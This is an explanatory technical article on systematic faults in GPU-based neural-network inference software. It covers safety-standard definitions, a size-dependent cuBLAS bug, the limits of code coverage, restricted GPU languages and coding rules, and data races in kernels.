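# Systematic faults in neural-network software on GPUs and how they are avoided and controlled

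## What systematic faults are and how a GPU runs a neural network

A systematic fault is a mistake in a system's specification, design, code, tools or configuration that produces the same failure whenever the conditions for it recur. A second, identical copy of the system contains the same mistake, so it fails together with the first. Someone has to find and correct the mistake, because replacing parts does not remove it.

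Safety engineers have dealt with systematic faults since software took over protective tasks from fixed hardware, and they now also find them in neural networks that run on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU is a processor that runs thousands of threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs also suit neural networks, whose arithmetic splits into small pieces that can run in parallel. The broader term "accelerator" also covers chips built only for neural networks.

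A neural network is a chain of numerical operations, called layers, whose weights are learned from training examples. Even if training produces the right function, the machine can compute that function incorrectly because of a fault in the chip or in the inference software, meaning all the software that executes a trained network in operation. For example, a detector that has learned to recognise pedestrians perfectly can still miss one if a library multiplies two matrices incorrectly.

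### Faults, errors and failures

People use "failure", "error" and "fault" interchangeably in everyday speech, but the terms have distinct meanings in dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. It defines an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or supposed cause of an error.

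A kernel is a function that many GPU threads execute in parallel. If one of its loops stops a step too early, the wrong loop limit is a fault, and the wrong number it leaves in memory is an error. If that error passes through the remaining layers and keeps a car from braking, the car has failed. Many errors never reach the output, and a fault stays dormant as long as it causes no error. The kernel may run correctly for years because nobody has used it on the one matrix size that triggers the fault.

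In safety-related uses of GPUs, a prediction must be correct and must also arrive within the time allowed, according to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026).

### Random and systematic

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system correctly performing its protective functions. It divides all failures of a safety-related system into two categories, random hardware failures and systematic failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes both definitions in full. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. Maintenance that doesn't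 change the design usually leaves the cause in place. An engineer can reproduce a systematic failure by recreating its cause.

Engineers also count temporary upsets, such as radiation flipping a memory bit, as random hardware faults. The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In *On the Safe Deployment of Matrix Multiplication in Massively Parallel Safety-Related Systems* (2022), researchers from the Ikerlan institute and two Barcelona centres ran the object detector YOLOv3 on a street photograph, and it found people and traffic lights. After they flipped one bit in a weight of the first layer, it missed all of these and reported objects that were not there, including three wine glasses and four dining tables. Flipping a different bit changed nothing, probably because of where the two bits sit in the number. Counted in 32-bit words, bits 734 and 705 fall in the same weight, but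 the harmful bit, 734, is in the exponent, while 705 is among the last digits of the fraction. A second GPU running the same network would almost certainly not suffer the same flip at the same moment, so comparing the two outputs would expose it.

A fault in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic on its GPUs, could make matrix multiplications of certain sizes return incorrect output, according to *cuBLAS Patches*, NVIDIA's release notes for its separate corrections to the library. To save time, cuBLAS sometimes splits the long sums inside a matrix multiplication into several pieces, and the fault could occur at certain lengths that the number of pieces did not divide evenly. Comparing results between affected GPUs would not reveal the fault, because every affected GPU with that version of the library would go wrong under the same conditions. The fault was introduced in Update 2 of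 version 12.6 of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2024) for that version are dated 7 November 2024. NVIDIA corrected the fault in one of the stand-alone patches that it began to issue on 9 March 2026, according to its notes for *CUDA Toolkit 12.9 Update 1*. The fault was therefore in released software for at least sixteen months.

A systematic fault can appear random. NVIDIA also corrected an error, present in cuBLAS since CUDA 12.8, that could corrupt results on recent GPUs only "under concurrent load", that is, while the GPU was also doing other work. A user would see occasional wrong answers without a pattern, much as with failing hardware. But failures are classified by their cause, however irregular they appear. This error was systematic because its cause was in the code, and a new version of the code removed it.

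### Why only random faults get a failure rate

Engineers can't predict when a particular chip will wear out, but given enough chips of one type, they can estimate how many will fail in a million hours. According to the notes to the definitions that Ladkin quotes, engineers can quantify failure rates from random hardware failures "with reasonable accuracy", but the events that lead to systematic failures are too hard to predict for accurate statistics. The cuBLAS fault is an example. Its rate per hour depends on which matrix sizes a customer's network contains, so the rate is zero for one network, while another may trigger the fault on every camera frame.

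According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the consultancy exida, the standards committees also left systematic failures out of failure-rate calculations because a change to the design or procedure could fix them permanently. This reasoning is convincing for mistakes that have been found, but it doesn't show how many remain, and safety engineers still argue about whether the exclusion is right. In practice, as Rajaram (2020) of the chip maker Texas Instruments explains, random hardware failures have to meet numerical limits, while manufacturers manage systematic ones through rigorous development and leave them out of the calculation.

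Systematic faults can still be the larger problem. IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, cites a study of 34 incidents with control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44 per cent of them, design and implementation in 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning in 6 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the incidents therefore had a primary cause that was present before anyone used the system. The sample is small and does not concern GPUs, but experience of this kind led the standard to focus less on worn-out components, the main concern of the 1970s.

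The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. A safety function is a specific protective task, such as opening a valve before a vessel bursts. A SIL 1 function reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each higher level multiplies that range by ten, up to a factor of 100,000 at SIL 4. In IEC's example, a machine without protection would kill one person about every 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens that to about 800 years.

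The level sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, which engineers check by calculation, and it also sets how strict the development methods have to be. For this second requirement, components are rated on a scale called systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating expresses confidence, without giving a probability, that a component's protection against systematic failure is good enough for the SIL of the same number. SILMETRIC's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014) gives the example of a temperature sensor with SC 2, whose temperature measurement meets the systematic requirements of SIL 2 provided that the user follows the safety manual.

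A component must meet the requirements for both failure rate and systematic capability. If its failure rate is good enough for SIL 3 but its systematic capability is only SC 2, it counts as SIL 2. Adding an identical second unit improves the failure rate but leaves the systematic capability at SC 2, since both units contain the same mistakes. This matters for GPUs because it is easy to install a second identical GPU but hard to obtain a truly different one.

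Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, the strictest. It also requires the hardware to satisfy numerical measures and the development process to follow rules. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), whether a chip complies with its ASIL often depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous hardware failures that a check detects. High diagnostic coverage is evidence about random faults, but not about mistakes in the kernels.

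### Avoidance and control

Fault avoidance is everything developers do to prevent or find faults before the software is used, including careful specifications, coding rules, reviews, tests and proofs. Fault control detects or contains the effects of the remaining faults during operation. Avizienis and colleagues use slightly different categories. Their fault prevention and fault removal together roughly make up avoidance, and their fault tolerance corresponds to control. They add fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain and what harm they could do.

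For systematic faults, the standards rely mainly on avoidance, but IEC 61508 also has requirements for controlling them in operation, since no development process catches everything. Developers could have found the cuBLAS fault before release by comparing the output of each layer of their network, at its real size, with a slow and simple reference calculation. In operation, checking the result against a second GPU with the same library would not have revealed the fault, because both would have returned the same wrong matrix. A check that used a different method of calculation would have been more likely to detect it.

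### From a layer to threads

The simplest kind of layer, a fully connected one, computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of all its inputs. For many input vectors at once, this is a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* writes the operation as

C = αAB + βC

where A holds the weights and has M rows and K columns, B holds the incoming values and has K rows and N columns, and C receives the M × N results. For a plain layer α is 1 and β is 0. Each result is a sum of K products, so the whole multiplication takes M × N × K steps of multiplying and adding. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, also come down to this operation, and *On the Safe Deployment of Matrix Multiplication in Massively Parallel Safety-Related Systems* puts its share of YOLOv3's running time at 67 per cent.

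Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 2,304 outputs and processes 1,536 input vectors together. This takes about 14.5 billion multiply-and-add steps. To spread these steps over the chip, the library cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles. If each tile holds 256 × 128 values, there are 9 × 12 = 108 tiles.

Each tile goes to one block, a group of threads that run on the same part of the chip and can exchange data there. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls such a part a streaming multiprocessor, and a large GPU has around a hundred of them. Within a block the hardware handles threads in warps of 32, which execute the same instruction together. When only some threads of a warp need to take a branch in the code, the others sit idle until it is done. The blocks themselves may run in any order, in parallel or one after another, so the code of one block must not rely on results from another.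 (Newer GPUs allow some exceptions.)

A GPU uses three main kinds of memory. Global memory is its large main memory, which every thread can access. Each block has its own shared memory, which is small, fast and located on the multiprocessor. Each thread has its own registers, which are faster still. Caches between these levels keep copies of recently used data, and the whole chip shares one of them.

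A block starts by copying a strip of A and a strip of B from global memory into shared memory. Its threads then load small pieces of the strips into registers, multiply them and add the products to running totals, also in registers. The block repeats this with the next strips along K until it reaches the end, then writes its finished tile to global memory. In NVIDIA's account of CUTLASS, its open-source collection of matrix kernels, the tiles shrink from block to warp to single thread. Because threads use data that other threads have copied into shared memory, they have to wait for one another at the right points.

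Matrices rarely fit the tiles exactly. If the layer above processes 1,544 vectors instead of 1,536, it needs a thirteenth column of tiles, in which only 8 of 128 columns hold real data. The kernel then needs extra code to keep threads from reading or writing beyond the edge of the matrix. NVIDIA states in its guide that its libraries prevent such invalid accesses, but it reports in its patch notes that some multiplications on two types of GPU could read out of bounds. The results were still correct, but in rare cases the reads caused a memory error. The extra column also increases the running time. The A100, a data-centre GPU, has 108 multiprocessors and finishes 108 tiles of this size in one round. The extra column brings the total to 117 tiles, and the last nine need a second round. The eight additional vectors therefore roughly double the running time, which matters for a system with a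 deadline.

The size-dependent cuBLAS fault occurred in a variant of this scheme. When M and N are small and K is large, there are too few tiles to occupy the chip, so the library also divides the K direction among several blocks and adds up their partial sums at the end. The fault occurred only when the number of pieces did not divide K evenly and the quotient, rounded down, was an exact multiple of the "stage size", the length of one loading step. With four pieces and a stage size of 64 (numbers chosen for illustration), K = 1,025, 1,026 and 1,027 meet both conditions, because each quotient rounds down to 256, which is 4 × 64. K = 1,024 and K = 1,028 are safe because four divides them evenly. In this example, only three sizes in every 256 trigger the fault, and a test suite that uses only powers of two would never include them. Layer sizes also tend to be round numbers, because NVIDIA recommends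 them for speed, and this may help to explain why the fault lasted so long.

cuBLAS normally chooses the tiling and the number of pieces for the user, using a built-in rule that selects the variant predicted to run fastest for the given dimensions. Changing the number of inputs a network processes together can therefore change which kernels it runs, and this can activate a dormant fault without any edit to the network.

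### The software between the model and the chip

The library is only one layer of several. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists the typical elements with examples. With the driver added, they are:

- **Framework:** the environment in which engineers build and train the network, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow.
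- **Model format:** the language of the file that holds the trained network, such as ONNX.
- **Graph compiler:** a tool that turns the network description into optimised code for a given chip, such as TensorRT or TVM.
- **Libraries:** ready-made kernels for common operations, such as cuDNN or CUTLASS.
- **Machine code:** the instructions the chip executes, which a compiler such as nvcc produces from the source code of the kernels.
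- **Driver:** the software that loads this code onto the GPU, manages its memory and starts the kernels.

According to the technical report, safety considerations should cover every element that helps create or execute the model. The report also sorts these elements into classes by how well existing safety standards fit them.

### Where such systems perform safety functions

Cars are the most advanced case. *A perspective on safety and real-time issues for GPU accelerated ADAS* (Sañudo Olmedo, Capodieci and Cavicchioli, 2018) already described the GPU as the most popular choice for pedestrian detection, line following and path planning in driver assistance. For industrial machines, *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples of safety functions. A camera and a neural network could trigger a protective stop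 when a person comes within reach of a robot.

Elsewhere, GPUs have narrower uses or are still at the research stage. Certified aircraft systems already contain GPUs, but for displays. *Comparison of GPU Computing Methodologies for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that software in standard CUDA or OpenCL, the two common languages for general computing on GPUs, cannot be certified, and tests graphics-based alternatives on an avionics-grade GPU. For rail, *Assessing and improving the suitability of model-based design for GPU-accelerated railway control* (Calderón, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2021) studies how engineers might develop GPU-based control systems. For space, Kosmidis (2023) describes a project with Airbus Defence and Space on embedded GPUs, which produced benchmarks that the European Space Agency requires in new projects it funds.

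Makers of general-purpose GPU software do not necessarily offer it for safety-critical use. NVIDIA states in the legal notice of its cuBLAS notes that its products are not designed or warranted for aircraft, space or life-support equipment, or for any application where a malfunction could reasonably be expected to injure someone. It adds that customers who use them in these ways do so at their own risk.

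## How far existing software safety rules reach into GPU code

Safety standards had detailed rules for software long before neural networks were used in cars and machines. Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing software, and Part 6 of ISO 26262 does the same for road vehicles. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 software methods in Part 6.

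Existing software safety rules assume that a programmer turns a specification into code. Nobody writes the weights of a trained network that way, so it is unclear whether the rules apply to neural networks. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which lists the software elements between the model and the chip, the rules apply to the lower software layers but only partly, or not at all, to the trained model.

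### The three classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes in full, sorts AI technology into three classes. Technology belongs to Class I if developers build and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. In Class III, existing standards are not enough and no known methods fill the gap. Each element gets its own class, so one product can contain all three.

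The argument for putting the lower layers in Class I is that a calculation can be separated from its parameters. A matrix multiplication is the same whether the network detects pedestrians or transcribes speech. Without its weights, a model contains little knowledge about the application, and the technical report compares it to the libraries and compilers of ordinary software. Engineers can therefore use the usual methods to check both the code that runs the model and the software that translates the model for the chip.

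The parameters tie the model to a purpose. If engineers set them by hand, as they can for a simple linear function, the result is still Class I. Learned parameters can also qualify as Class I if someone can analyse and verify them afterwards. The weights of a neural network are usually too complex for that, which puts the trained model in Class II or III. In one of the report's examples, a network that interprets camera images for a car's protective functions falls into Class II, because methods exist for dealing with problems such as images unlike those in the training data.

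The assessment depends on the usage level as well as the class. Usage levels range from A1, where the AI technology can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, to D, where it has no influence on the safety function. At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for any class. At the other levels, the report gives no acceptable way to use Class III technology.

Read literally, the definition of Class I requires the developer to have built and reviewed the library under a safety standard, and it is not enough that someone could do so. Being written in C++ does not make a general-purpose library Class I if its supplier never followed IEC 61508.

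### What Annex A claims for CUDA libraries

Annex A of the technical report goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3, in 19 tables, and comments on how each applies to AI. Several comments separate elements that do not depend on the use case, with "CUDA C++ libraries" as the example, from elements that do, namely the models. For the techniques most relevant to GPU code, they come to this:

| Technique | CUDA C++ libraries | Trained model |
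|---|---|---|
| Suitable, strongly typed language; language subset | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Coding standard | Applicable, with reservations about some rules | Very difficult |
| 100% structural coverage | Applicable | Applicable to the code describing the model, but the input space is hard to cover |
| Static analysis | Applicable | Applicable to the code describing the model, but can be more difficult |
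| Formal proof | Possible for portions of code | Hardly possible for a whole application |
| Certified tools | Difficult where off-the-shelf software is involved | Same comment |

A language subset leaves out the parts of a programming language that often lead to mistakes. Static analysis examines code without running it, and a formal proof shows mathematically that code meets its specification for every permitted input.

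The IEC 61508-3 table on coding standards calls for limited use of pointers, interrupts and recursion, and for no dynamic objects or variables, meaning data whose memory the program obtains while running. Annex A describes these measures as applicable to CUDA C++ libraries, but adds that the rules on dynamic objects and variables sometimes do not suit modern programming styles. This reservation matters a great deal for GPUs because CUDA programs normally obtain their GPU memory dynamically.

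The annex classifies TensorFlow, which is used for training, as off-the-shelf software, but describes TensorRT, which prepares the model for operation, as certified. How much assurance such a certificate provides depends on the rules for tool qualification.

The split between libraries and models makes sense because the libraries have a specification. For a matrix multiplication, the specification is the formula, and a tester can calculate the right answer for any input, within rounding. A requirement such as "Detect all pedestrians" is much less precise. The annex raises the question of how to define all possible cases, and mentions a person in a wheelchair.

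Annex A is weak evidence, though. It is an example and sets no requirements, and most of its entries are a sentence or two without a worked case. "Applicable" means only that a technique makes sense for this type of code, not that anyone has applied it to a particular library or that the library would pass.

### Why branch coverage says little about a network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, which matters because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage also requires each decision to have produced every possible outcome. The strictest common form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) describes how the depth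 of coverage expected under ISO 26262 varies with the ASIL.

In ordinary control software, the branches contain much of the behaviour. For example, a program may close a valve when the temperature exceeds a limit, and a test suite that never takes that branch leaves the valve closure untested. A neural network distinguishes between inputs through its weights. The fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 2,304 outputs has about 9.4 million weights, but its code can be three nested loops around one multiplication and one addition. A single input runs every line and takes every loop decision both ways. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the network useless, but coverage would still be 100 per cent.

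Many networks then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Implementing it with an "if" statement adds one branch to the code. One negative and one positive value anywhere in the layer are enough to cover both outcomes, although the layer's 2,304 outputs have 2²³⁰⁴ possible combinations of signs. Compilers can turn the function into a single "maximum" instruction, which leaves no branch. Annex A notes that deep neural networks typically have no branching statements, and proposes measuring their complexity by the number of nodes, connections and layers instead of lines of code.

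Coverage is more informative for the kernels, which contain branches for incomplete tiles at the edge of a matrix, for sums split among several blocks and for different data types. But full branch coverage would not necessarily have exposed the size-dependent cuBLAS fault. In the earlier example, with four pieces and a stage size of 64, K = 1,024 divides evenly and K = 1,030 doesn't, so tests with these two lengths could cover both outcomes of a check for uneven division. Neither test triggers the fault, which needs a length such as 1,025. We can only guess whether cuBLAS's own tests missed the fault in this way, because its source code is not public.

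The meaning of "covered" is also less clear on a GPU, because thousands of threads run the same kernel. RKTracer, which sells a coverage tool, counts a line as covered when at least one thread has executed it. This definition carries over easily from ordinary software, but it is weak, because a line in a block of 256 threads counts as covered even if 255 of them skipped it. It also doesn't record the order in which the threads ran. RKTracer's product page, *Code coverage for GPU*, advertises measurement on the GPU itself for every level up to MC/DC. Tools to measure coverage therefore exist, but it is harder to establish what a high figure proves.

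Code coverage of 100 per cent is also hard to reach. *Assisted Coverage Closure* gives two common reasons: defensive code, which handles situations that should never occur, and code that is inactive in a given mode of operation. A general GPU library probably has a lot of inactive code, since any one network uses only a few of its kernel variants.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the rules for cars

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers how the old and new rules relate. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which can be issued faster than a full standard. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while its companion ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that cannot cope with fog. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data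 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends both standards for AI elements.

ISO 26262 therefore still applies to the software around and beneath the network. ISO/PAS 8800 has one clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and another that maps the two documents' levels of description onto each other. Much of the rest covers topics with no equivalent in ISO 26262, especially training data, from its requirements to its maintenance.

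The mapping is necessary because ISO 26262 requires evidence for individual software components as well as for the finished system. Developers have to specify the software safety requirements, verify each unit and then test the units together. A unit is the smallest piece of software that developers test by itself, and it isn't obvious what that is in a neural network. An annex of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with identifying them.

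A layer is a more practical unit to test than a single neuron or the whole network. A neuron is too small to have a meaningful requirement, and nobody can completely specify the requirement for the whole network. A layer's formula is its specification, and a reference calculation can check it. Unit tests of layers would show whether the software computes them correctly, but other methods would have to check the choice of weights. The tests have to run on the final compiled version because graph compilers often merge several layers into one kernel, so a layer in the developer's design may no longer exist as separate code on the chip.

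### What audits of driving software found

In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, Tabani and colleagues (2019) measured how far Apollo, an autonomous driving framework from the Chinese company Baidu, complied with many of the standard's software recommendations on design, implementation and testing. They pointed out that a large part of such software comes from the mainstream market and was never meant for cars.

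According to the summary in *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026), the audit found significant gaps, especially in modules that rely on GPU-accelerated deep learning libraries. This is a serious problem for the argument of TR 5469, because the layers it treats as suitable for existing rules were among those where Apollo, a widely used system, followed the rules least. The result shows that in 2019 one could not assume suppliers had written compliant libraries, but it doesn't refute the argument, since they still could. Apollo has also changed since then, so the findings describe an old version.

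In November 2025, Camara and colleagues collected the public code behind entries on two leaderboards for three-dimensional object detection, KITTI and NuScenes, and examined 178 repositories with automatic analysis tools. They called a repository ready for production if it had no critical errors, which stop the program from running or crash it, and no high-severity security problems. Only 13 of the 178 (7.3 per cent) met this standard. Popular repositories had no fewer errors than obscure ones.

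In 69 repositories, the code caught an error and then ignored it, a common pattern that is a good example of a systematic fault. If a program ignores a failure to load the file with the trained weights, it continues with whatever weights it had before. The detector still produces output and gives no alarm.

The study analysed only Python code, so its figures are not direct evidence about CUDA kernels. It also used research code, which a manufacturer would normally rework. It counted import errors as critical, but analysis tools can report an import error because a package is missing on the computer that runs the analysis, so the count may include false alarms. The study does show the quality of the code from which many products start.

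### Restricted languages and interfaces

Trompouki and Kosmidis (2018) argued in *Brook Auto* that every CUDA or OpenCL program, however well written, breaks several ISO 26262 rules because of how these languages work. Both languages rely on pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. A programmer has to keep pointers to CPU memory apart from pointers to GPU memory, and has to copy exactly the right amount of data between the two memories. Programs also allocate GPU memory while running, so the maximum they will need is hard to establish. A program that fails to release memory can eventually make the GPU unusable. An invalid memory access in a kernel often crashes the driver and forces a restart, so a fault in one task affects all the others.

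The car industry solved similar problems in ordinary C code with MISRA C, a set of rules that restricts the language. Trompouki and Kosmidis considered this impossible for CUDA and OpenCL, because programs need the features that the rules would have to ban. They concluded that neither language is usable at ASIL D. Annex A of TR 5469 gives a much more favorable assessment, "applicable".

The disagreement is partly about how literally to take the rules. A program that allocates all its GPU memory at start-up, in fixed amounts, still uses pointers and allocation calls, but its memory use has a known maximum and it cannot run out during a journey. An assessor could accept that as a justified deviation. Loops without an upper limit, or a GPU driver that crashes the whole system, are harder to justify.

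Trompouki and Kosmidis developed an alternative, Brook Auto, which is a subset of an older GPU language called Brook. Brook Auto has no pointers or recursion. Data come in "streams" of fixed size, and every loop needs an upper limit, so tools can work out the maximum memory use and number of loop passes before the program runs. The compiler translates the code into operations of OpenGL ES 2.0, a graphics interface, and treats arrays of numbers as images.

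Going through a graphics interface has a regulatory advantage. Trompouki and Kosmidis point out in *DO-178C Certification of General-Purpose GPU Software* that authorities have already certified drivers for OpenGL SC 2.0, the safety-critical version of the interface, for cockpit displays at aviation's highest level of rigour. OpenGL SC 2.0 also bans compiling GPU code during operation. Brook Auto can also produce ordinary sequential CPU code, so developers can measure structural coverage with existing tools, though only at the source-code level.

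Out-of-bounds array access cannot crash these programs. Depending on the settings, the hardware returns the value at the edge of the array or wraps around to the other side. Trompouki and Kosmidis count this as a safety benefit, and it does keep the system running. For a neural network it also has a drawback, because a wrong index yields a plausible but wrong number, whereas a crash would have revealed the mistake.

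How much slower Brook Auto code runs depends on what it is compared with. On a small embedded GPU, a Brook Auto matrix multiplication reached between 50 and 90 per cent of the speed of a version written by hand for the same graphics interface. The Brook Auto version took less than two hours and 70 lines to write, while the hand-written version took more than a year and 1,500 lines. In *Comparison of GPU Computing Methodologies for Safety-Critical Systems*, the computing part of a prototype for vision-based aircraft navigation ran at 2,500 frames per second in Brook Auto and 4,500 in hand-written OpenGL SC 2.0. The two versions gave bit-identical results, and both ran far faster than the 60 frames per second the display needed.

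Neither test compares Brook Auto with CUDA on a modern chip or includes a neural network. OpenGL SC 2.0 images hold only four 8-bit values per point, so programs have to convert larger numbers to and from this format. OpenGL SC 2.0 also gives no access to the matrix units that make recent GPUs fast at inference. Brook Auto shows that a compliant GPU language is possible, but it is poorly suited to running today's large networks.

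Newer interfaces are designed to keep more of the hardware's power. The Khronos Group, the industry consortium responsible for OpenGL and OpenCL, released Vulkan SC 1.0 in March 2022 (*Khronos Releases Vulkan SC 1.0 Open Standard for Safety-Critical Accelerated Graphics*, 2022). It derives from Vulkan 1.2, an interface for both graphics and general computing. Developers must compile all GPU code in advance, and a program must reserve its resources at the start. This should slow operation only slightly, since the compiled kernels can be the same as in ordinary Vulkan. According to the Khronos Group, several suppliers had implementations that passed the official conformance tests at the time of release. AI-Radar's *The Khronos Group Introduces Vulkan SC SDK for Safety-Critical Use* reports that the group has since added a development kit. Vulkan SC simplifies the interface between program and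 driver but doesn't check whether the kernels are correct.

SYCL, another Khronos standard, lets programmers write CPU and GPU code together in C++. A working group began work on a safety-critical version, SYCL SC, in March 2023. The Khronos Group (2025) timeline lists release years for earlier safety standards, but for SYCL SC it lists only the year the working group started.

SYCL has two ways of handling memory. With buffers, SYCL itself moves data between CPU and GPU. Unified shared memory is harder to reconcile with safety rules because programmers use pointers and allocate memory dynamically, which the rules discourage. *Evaluation of SYCL Suitability for High-Performance Critical Systems*, by Kosmidis, Peralta and Trompouki, found buffers simpler but slower. It judged unified shared memory the better compromise, partly because SYCL computes each thread's array position automatically,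 which removes one source of mistakes.

Rodriguez, Pedernales and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented GPU Programming via Language Restriction*, measured the overhead of restrictions on SYCL. They began with a lane-detection program in the modelling tool Simulink, generated CUDA code from it and translated that into SYCL. Another tool then applied restrictions based on recommendations in ISO 26262-6. For example, it paired every pointer with the size of its memory area and made kernels wait for one another at fixed points.

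Translation to SYCL alone made each step of the program take 1.17 to 1.45 times as long as in CUDA. With the restrictions, each step took 1.67 to 2.06 times as long as in CUDA, depending on the GPU and the type of memory, and the extra waiting is a likely cause. A system that used half of its allowed time in CUDA could therefore miss its deadline in restricted SYCL. The restricted code also still contains pointers and fixed-size allocation calls, a compromise that an assessor would have to accept. Rodriguez and colleagues call the workflow promising for the stage before certification, but not yet a compliant ISO 26262 process.

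SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, takes a stricter approach. Its tools can prove before a program runs that it will never access memory outside an array, whatever the input. AdaCore has adapted its compiler so that Ada and SPARK code can run on NVIDIA GPUs. Because these checks happen before operation, they don't slow the program down. For single kernels, they come close to the formal proof that Annex A describes as possible for portions of code. But most networks depend on large libraries written in other languages, which somebody would have to rewrite.

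### Coding rules and analysers for CUDA

Most developers will stay with CUDA, for which NVIDIA published its own rules in *CUDA C++ Guidelines for Robust and Safety Critical Programming* (2023). Developers have to follow mandatory rules without exception, need a formal deviation to depart from required ones, and may depart from advisory ones. The section for safety-critical code forbids, among other things, kernels that start other kernels and assembly instructions inside GPU code.

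Many of the rules concern mistakes that hardly exist in ordinary C++. For example, a CPU program launches a kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the kernel then writes to an invalid address, the launch has already been reported as successful. The error appears only at a later call, which may be unrelated to the cause, and it goes unreported if the program ends first. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to check for errors after every call and to wait for all outstanding work before the program ends. Following these rules barely slows a program, but waiting after every kernel to find errors immediately loses some of the overlap that makes GPUs fast.

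NVIDIA describes the guidelines as not comprehensive. They cover only the differences between CUDA and standard C++ and are meant to be used with a general set of rules such as MISRA. They contain no general ban on pointers or dynamic memory, so the conflict that Trompouki and Kosmidis described remains.

Analysis tools can now check CUDA code against these rules automatically. The software company Qt offers a checker for NVIDIA's guidelines that also supports MISRA and CERT's security rules. Its documentation, Qt's *CUDA*, lists an additional rule that bans "warp collective" operations, which let the threads of a warp exchange data directly. This rule is stricter than NVIDIA's guidelines, which allow such operations under certain conditions. Fast kernels often use them to add up values, so in many of these kernels developers would have to justify exceptions or accept slower code.

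Static analysis tools for CUDA libraries do exist, as Annex A assumes, but CUDA code is harder to analyse than ordinary C++. Qt's *CUDA's Impact on Static Code Analysis* gives several reasons. CUDA code makes heavy use of C++ templates, which generate many versions of the same function, and a program can contain different code for different generations of GPU. The analyser also has to account for the many orders in which parallel threads can carry out their steps. A kernel can follow the coding rules on every line and still give a wrong result in one of those orders.

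## Faults from threads that run in the wrong order

Suppose four threads of one block add the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, stored in cells 0 to 3 of shared memory. In the first step, thread 0 adds cell 2 to cell 0 and gets 1 + 3 = 4, while thread 1 adds cell 3 to cell 1 and gets 2 + 4 = 6. In the second step, thread 0 adds cell 1 to cell 0 and gets 4 + 6 = 10. Neural networks compute many such sums with more threads and steps, for example in layers that turn scores into probabilities.

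Thread 0 must not start the second step before thread 1 has finished the first. Programmers ensure this with a barrier, a point in the code where each thread of a block waits until all the others have arrived. Without the barrier, thread 0 may read cell 1 while the cell still holds its old value, 2. The kernel then returns 4 + 2 = 6 and reports no error.

This mistake is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program determines which access comes first.

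A barrier in the wrong place is also a fault. Only threads 0 and 1 have work to do in the first step, so the code for that step is in a branch that threads 2 and 3 skip. If the programmer puts the barrier inside the branch, threads 2 and 3 never reach it. This is called barrier divergence, and CUDA doesn't define what happens next. The kernel may hang, or it may continue with wrong data. *Characterizing and Detecting CUDA Program Bugs* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes such a fault in the ArrayFire library. The library's developers corrected it by moving the barrier out of the branch.

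### Why an intermittent fault can be systematic

A kernel with a missing barrier may return 10 a million times and then return 6 for the same input. The fault is still systematic, because its cause is a missing line of code. Whether it causes a wrong result depends on the timing of the threads as well as the input.

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a kernel from FlashMLA, a library for large language models. The kernel reused a memory area before other threads had finished reading it. On NVIDIA's B200 GPU, it passed all 1,534 tests. When the researchers inserted a delay before the last of these reads, 637 of the tests gave wrong outputs. The delay changed only the timing, which CUDA doesn't guarantee. With an extra barrier, the kernel passed all the tests despite the delay.

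Because timing varies, two GPUs running the same faulty kernel may not fail on the same camera frame. Comparing their outputs could therefore expose some of these failures, though never the size-dependent cuBLAS fault. Detection still depends on chance, because two identical chips with the same workload may also have the same timing.

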